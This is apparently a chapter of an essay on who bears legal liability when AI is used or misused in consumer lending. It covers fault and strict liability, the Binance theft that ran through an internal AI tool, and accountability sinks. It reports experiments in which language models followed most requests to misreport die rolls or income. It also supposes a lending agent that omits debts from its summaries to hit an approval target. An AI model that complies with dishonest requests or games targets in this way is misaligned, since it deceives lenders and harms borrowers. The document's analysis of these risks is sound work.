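Under fault-based liability, the victims bear the remaining €30,000 because the vendor was careful, whereas under strict liability the vendor bears it. If the vendor earns only €20,000 a year from the model after paying for the tests, a fault rule lets it keep selling a product that costs other people more than the vendor earns. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a fault standard makes people more careful but does not make them do a dangerous thing less often.

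Defenders of the fault standard can reply that a product may be worth more than the profit it earns. The model may also help people whom older methods would have refused, a benefit worth, say, €25,000 a year to them. The total benefit is then €45,000 against €30,000 of harm, but strict liability might still drive the product off the market because the vendor cannot charge those people for the benefit. Small firms may also leave a market if they cannot insure against harms that no test would have found. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, made a broader version of this argument in the European Parliament's October debate. Stanciuc reports that she said the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

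But the AI Act does not compensate victims, so it cannot replace liability rules. In the same debate, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison works well for insulin apps and cars, where anyone can see the injury and the manufacturer knows far more than the victim about what went wrong. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to argue about testing practices, which she could hardly do successfully.

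Strict and fault-based liability are closer in practice than their names suggest. A claimant under the Product Liability Directive must still show that the product was less safe than people can expect, and the defence for undiscoverable defects brings back the question of what the manufacturer could have known. Article 82 of the GDPR nominally bases liability on responsibility for a breach, but it requires the organisation to disprove its own responsibility, which spares the victim most of the difficulty of proving fault.

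The phone charger comparison fails for many loan decisions. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people who each have a 20% chance of not repaying. About 800 of them would have repaid, but nobody can find out which 800. If the lender were strictly liable for every mistaken refusal, courts could not identify the victims, and making the lender compensate all 1,000 would penalise it for ordinary caution. For predictions like these, courts can sensibly judge only whether the lender built, tested and used the model with reasonable care and without discrimination.

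A false fact is different because the lender can check it. Here, the bureau's records would show that the default belonged to another woman. There is a strong case for making lenders pay when they refuse someone because of a false fact about them, even if nobody was careless. The lender could then try to recover the money from the bureau, the vendor or the model developer. The applicant would need to prove only that the record was wrong and that it led to the refusal. The best objection is that lenders would pass some of the cost on to borrowers. But checking an uncertain record against a date of birth takes only a few minutes, and lenders would have more reason to do it if they had to pay for the mistakes.

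## Who answers when AI is misused

Nobody at the lender meant to wrong the woman with the "possible" default; the engineers wanted a tidy page, and the officer wanted to finish her files. But some people use or manipulate AI systems for a harmful or forbidden purpose, and when that happens the lender has an obvious person to blame. Whether anyone else must also answer depends on who misused the system and who could have stopped them.

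| Who misuses the system | Example at the lender | What the wrongdoer answers for | Who else could have prevented it, and what they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | A thief takes over the agent's account and has it approve loans to invented people | The fraud | The lender, for access the agent did not need; the vendor, for a known weakness it left open |
| An employee | An officer has the agent fetch her former husband's bank statements | Invading his privacy and breaking her employer's rules | The lender, for letting the agent open files with no loan application attached |
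| A customer | An applicant changes the income on her online form until the model approves her | The false statement | The lender, for accepting an income without a document |
| The organisation itself | Managers tell staff to say "the computer decided" and give them no way to reopen a case | The refusals, and the missing explanations | The board, for permitting it; the vendor, if it sold the model as a way to avoid disputes |

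Intent varies considerably in these cases. The thief means to steal money, and the officer means to pry. The applicant means to deceive the lender but may intend to repay the loan. The managers may mean no harm to any applicant and only want to avoid awkward conversations.

### When a wrongdoer's guilt clears the company

A company answers for how a criminal got the access he used in a fraud or a leak. Companies usually point out afterwards that a criminal did it, which is often true, but his guilt for what he did with the access does not reduce theirs. Two European cases show roughly how far a company's responsibility extends.

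In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. A woman sued the agency because she feared someone would misuse her details. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that a break-in does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it also held that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate, and could not escape liability merely because outsiders had done the damage.

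In 2014, an internal auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, resentful after a disciplinary case, leaked the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues. He went to prison for eight years, and colleagues sued the company. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable for his wrongdoing, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing the company's business. The trial judge had already found that no failure in the company's safeguards caused the leak.

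The lender that employed the prying officer could therefore have a good defence if it had limited the agent to applicants' files and checked the access logs. If the agent could open any customer's statements and nobody checked the logs, the lender must explain its own failure.

### Foreseeable misuse and the duty to secure a system

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" before selling it, take suitable measures against those risks, and warn customers in the instructions about the ones it knows of. Such misuse includes a lender running a consumer-loan model on small businesses, as well as unintended uses that may result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider isn't expected to plan for uses it couldn't reasonably foresee, such as a dating site ranking its members by credit score.

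A separate provision on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit its weaknesses and change its behaviour or output, for instance by tampering with its training data. The protection must be appropriate to the circumstances, so a successful attack does not automatically put the vendor in breach. These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring.

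The lender already has security duties. The GDPR requires it to protect personal data with appropriate measures, taking into account the cost of each measure and the risk. If the lender is a bank, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also applied to it since January 2025. Under that law, a financial firm must limit access to its systems to what approved work requires, and its management body bears the final responsibility for technology risk. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its duties under the law even when it buys technology from a vendor.

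The new Product Liability Directive also applies when an attack injures someone. If a criminal exploits a defect in an insulin app and changes a patient's dose, his part in the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. The manufacturer may try to recover the money from him if he is found. The rule seems fair to the patient, who had no say in how the manufacturer secured the app.

### The Binance theft

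On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) describes the company's incident report, which traces the theft to intruders who had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October, the intruders used one of Binance's own AI tools to help take control of two more developers' systems.

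The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which a compromised AI coding tool helped the intruders reach an engineer's laptop. Neither article establishes what the tool had permission to do, who had approved those permissions, or whether the theft would have failed without it.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the new thing was "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did". In his view, every other step was familiar and needed no AI model. Security specialists have spent years asking what criminals could do with AI, but much less time asking what they could do with the AI tools that companies install for their own staff. Segal sells security products, so he has a reason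 to stress new dangers, but his point doesn't depend on his expertise. An AI tool inside a company has some of the company's access, and whoever controls the tool can use that access.

According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), Binance's co-chief executive said in late November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, and would now restrict employees to the information their jobs require. This is not an admission that the looser permissions let the thieves in, but it does suggest that someone chose speed over limits on access, and it is fair to ask that person why.

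The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, but North Korea denies it. No court is likely to question the thieves soon, so Binance has done most of the answering. It apologised and promised to cover customers' losses. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. A court in Abu Dhabi later issued a freezing order that *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’* (Nagraj, 2026) describes as one of the largest on record. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that the FBI seized more than $1.2 billion, and that Binance announced on the same day that it had replaced everything stolen.

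Paying customers back has not ended the inquiry. Abu Dhabi's financial regulator, which oversees Binance's global operations, is reviewing the company's governance, its use of outside suppliers and the way it stores customers' assets. As of 7 December it had made no formal finding that outsourcing led to the breach. The review is an example of a forum questioning a victim of crime about its own conduct, which is useful even if Binance was honest.

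Segal also noticed that blaming employees can discourage them from reporting a breach. One of the engineers the intruders deceived had been looking for a new job. Anyone in that position who later suspects a trick has to admit to the job search to report it, so he may stay quiet while the damage spreads. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting such a mistake. The lender could make the same promise to officers who think they have given an outsider access to the agent.

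### Delegation and dishonesty

Misuse is harder to recognise when a manager asks an agent for a result without asking how it gets there than when an employee reads her former husband's statements. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports 13 experiments on what people ask of machines in such conditions.

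In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for each roll reported as a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. The true rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting only sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to have a machine report them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it.

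| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

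In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable each way of instructing the machine is. A person who types "report six when the roll is one" has to recognise that she is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

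The 15% figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have scored about 14%. Some participants may also have thought they were allowed to choose any option on the screen. The fall from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, is harder to explain in these ways because those participants had to enter the false numbers themselves.

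Next, the researchers compared how people and AI models respond to instructions. They asked 390 participants to write instructions in their own words, some for a person and some for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that participants requested more of it from machines than from people. But the models complied with requests for full cheating far more often than people did. People followed about 25% to 40% of these requests across this task and a later one, although they lost money by refusing. The researchers gave the models 55 such requests. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%.

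In the later task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, less than in the earlier task but still well above the human rate. Participants also intended machines to declare slightly less than people, 82.9% of income against 85.0%.

Warnings to the models had mixed results. The researchers tried a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They placed each one in either the system's standing instructions or the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only version that stopped most of the cheating by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, while the older GPT-4 responded to every version.

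All four models are old by 2026 standards, and no direct replication on current ones appears to have been published. Newer models may refuse more, though among these four the newer ones refused less. Related experiments are more reassuring about people. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated others about as generously when someone had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model took over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative when a group faced a shared danger. Neither experiment paid people to have a machine lie for them, so the results limit the conclusion from Köbis's work without contradicting it.

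### What this means for vague targets

Suppose the lender's sales manager tells the agent to raise the approval rate by ten points this quarter. The agent starts leaving small debts out of its summaries, so scores rise and officers approve people who cannot afford to repay. The manager truthfully says he never asked for false summaries.

The experiments do not show how often this would happen. The dial controlled a simple program that the researchers had written to inflate the numbers, not an agent that found its own way to a target. A written target also resembles the instructions that participants wrote in their own words, which were much more honest than the dial settings. But the experiments do give the lender reason to worry that a manager may find it easier to want a dishonest result if he doesn't have to describe it, and that an agent may not object where a loan officer might.

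Targets without limits lead to misconduct among people too. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 of these employees by 2016, but a regulator didn't ban the former chief executive from banking and fine him $17.5 million until 2020. If the lender used an AI agent, it would have no junior staff to dismiss and nobody who might complain to a regulator.

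The person who sets a target should therefore answer for the methods she leaves open, at least those a competent manager would have thought of. If the sales manager wants more approvals, he should also state what the agent must not do to get them, such as omit a debt or round up an income. The lender can enforce the most important prohibitions in ordinary software, and it should save every target as it saves other instructions. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and a manager who knows his exact words are on file has reason to choose them carefully.

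They also recommend letting people decline to delegate. In both the die-roll and the tax experiments, 74% of participants said afterwards they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. If a lender makes every officer use the agent, it loses whatever restraint comes from officers doing the job themselves.

### Customers who game the system

A loan applicant can honestly improve her score by paying off a credit card before applying, even if she does it because she knows the model rewards it. She has changed the facts, so the lender has no complaint. But if she tries six different incomes until one passes, she has lied, since at most one of them can be true. The model may not distinguish between the two cases, so the lender has to do so by other means, such as asking for a payslip or flagging forms resubmitted with new figures.

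People may be more likely to tell this kind of lie to a machine. A study by Cohn and colleagues, cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person, and that dishonest people preferred the machine. A lender that saves on staff by replacing an interview with an online form should expect more false statements and budget for checking them.

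The applicant answers for her lie, even if the form made it easy, but the lender answers for the consequences to others. If its vendor later retrains the model on loans that people obtained with inflated incomes, a stated income of €3,000 will predict repayment less well than it used to. Honest applicants with that income will then get lower scores and will probably never learn why. An applicant who lied may also end up with a debt she cannot afford, and under consumer credit law the lender is expected to have checked whether she could repay it.

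### Using AI to escape blame

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a decision seems to come from a rule or a system and nobody can be found who made it. One example is the airline gate employee who has to tell passengers about a decision she did not make and cannot change. Passengers can shout at her, but their complaints never reach anyone who could change the policy. For Davies, the essential feature is that what happens to the people affected has no influence on the people in charge.

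Such sinks can easily develop from a series of sensible cost cuts, so Nguyen and colleagues' description of them as designed to absorb blame is probably too strong as a general rule. The lender closes its branch counter, moves complaints to a call centre, gives the call centre a script, and leaves the script's author with no way to learn how the calls go. Although nobody planned this, an applicant with a false record against her now has no one she can persuade that it is wrong.

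The management scholars Mikko Vesa and Janne Tienari address intent with the term "rationalized unaccountability", an ideology that presents AI as objective and free of human influence, which lets people in organisations shield themselves from the consequences of using it. This belief, or pretence, makes an accountability sink, which is an arrangement of jobs and procedures, look respectable. A spokesman for the lender might say that its model treats every applicant alike. This could be true, but it would not answer a woman whose complaint is that the lender used someone else's default.

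It is hard to tell convenience from bad faith, because managers seldom write down that they want to avoid blame. One sign of bad faith is that management takes credit for the model's decisions only when they turn out well. For example, the lender might credit management in its annual report for the low default rate since it adopted the model, but attribute refusals to the model alone in its letters to applicants. Another sign is a manager's failure to act on complaints. If she learns that staff cannot correct false records and changes nothing, she has chosen that arrangement even if she did not design it.

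There are good reasons for some insulation. Fixed rules prevent officials from making exceptions for friends or bribes, and they have protected many applicants from a bank manager's prejudices. A call-centre worker also shouldn't have to defend a lending policy to a furious stranger. But all of these benefits remain if staff pass complaints on to someone who can change the rule. The lender can bar its staff from making exceptions and still send each disputed record to the head of consumer lending's team, assigned to a named person with a deadline.

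Staff who read out the script are responsible only for being honest about it. Management is responsible for the refusals, as if people had made them, and for blocking the explanation. Courts have shown little patience with companies that blame the AI outright, as Air Canada found when it denied responsibility for what its chatbot said. An accountability sink is more effective because most people give up before they reach court, so the company needs no legal argument.

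### How much misuse developers should have to prevent

If a forger uses an image model to produce false payslips, the lender loses money and the forger is guilty. The model's developer earned a subscription fee and may have made the fraud easier, though it had no direct dealings with the lender. People disagree sharply about what the developer should have done.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, acted against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could turn a few vague words into a customer review with invented details. The majority thought Rytr had supplied the means to deceive shoppers. Two commissioners dissented, arguing that the tool had lawful uses and that the commission was punishing a company for what its customers might do. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr.

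On the argument from control, duties should fall on whoever can see and stop the misuse. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a request, notice that one account has asked for 300 payslips, and close that account. It usually can't tell whether a single payslip is meant for fraud or for a payroll company testing its software, but the lender can find out by phoning the employer. As agents spread, each company also has less control over misuse. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organisations interact on the open internet, many of the available safeguards depend on shared infrastructure and collective action.

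Cost is the usual objection to broad duties. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's filter screens a million requests a day, including 100 attempts to forge payslips. It stops 90 of the forgeries but also refuses one legitimate request in a thousand, or about 1,000 a day. If each forgery would cost a lender €5,000 and each mistaken refusal causes a user €10 of trouble, the filter prevents €450,000 of loss for about €10,000 and is worthwhile. If it instead stopped 90 pranks that would each do €50 of harm, it would prevent only €4,500 of loss and would not be worthwhile. Even when a filter is worthwhile, developers may do too little without a legal duty, because the lenders gain the €450,000 while the developer pays for the filter and deals with the annoyed users.

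The problem is hardest with open models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A lender can then keep its customers' data on its own computers, researchers can examine the model, and small firms depend less on a few large suppliers. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. A strict duty to prevent misuse after release would in effect ban releasing the weights. Defenders of open models, including Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in a 2024 paper, therefore want regulators to consider marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. An open model may add little to the risk of forged payslips, for example, since image-editing software has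 existed for decades.

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, except for models it classes as posing systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and secure the model itself, whether or not they publish the weights.

That division seems about right, because the lender stands between the forger and the loan and has the means and the motive to check. A developer can fairly leave much of the checking to the lender, provided the developer acts on patterns of abuse that only it can see. But if someone uses a model to help design a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, there may be no deployer who could refuse. The developer is then the last organisation able to prevent the harm, and if it plans to publish the model's weights, its last chance to act is before release.
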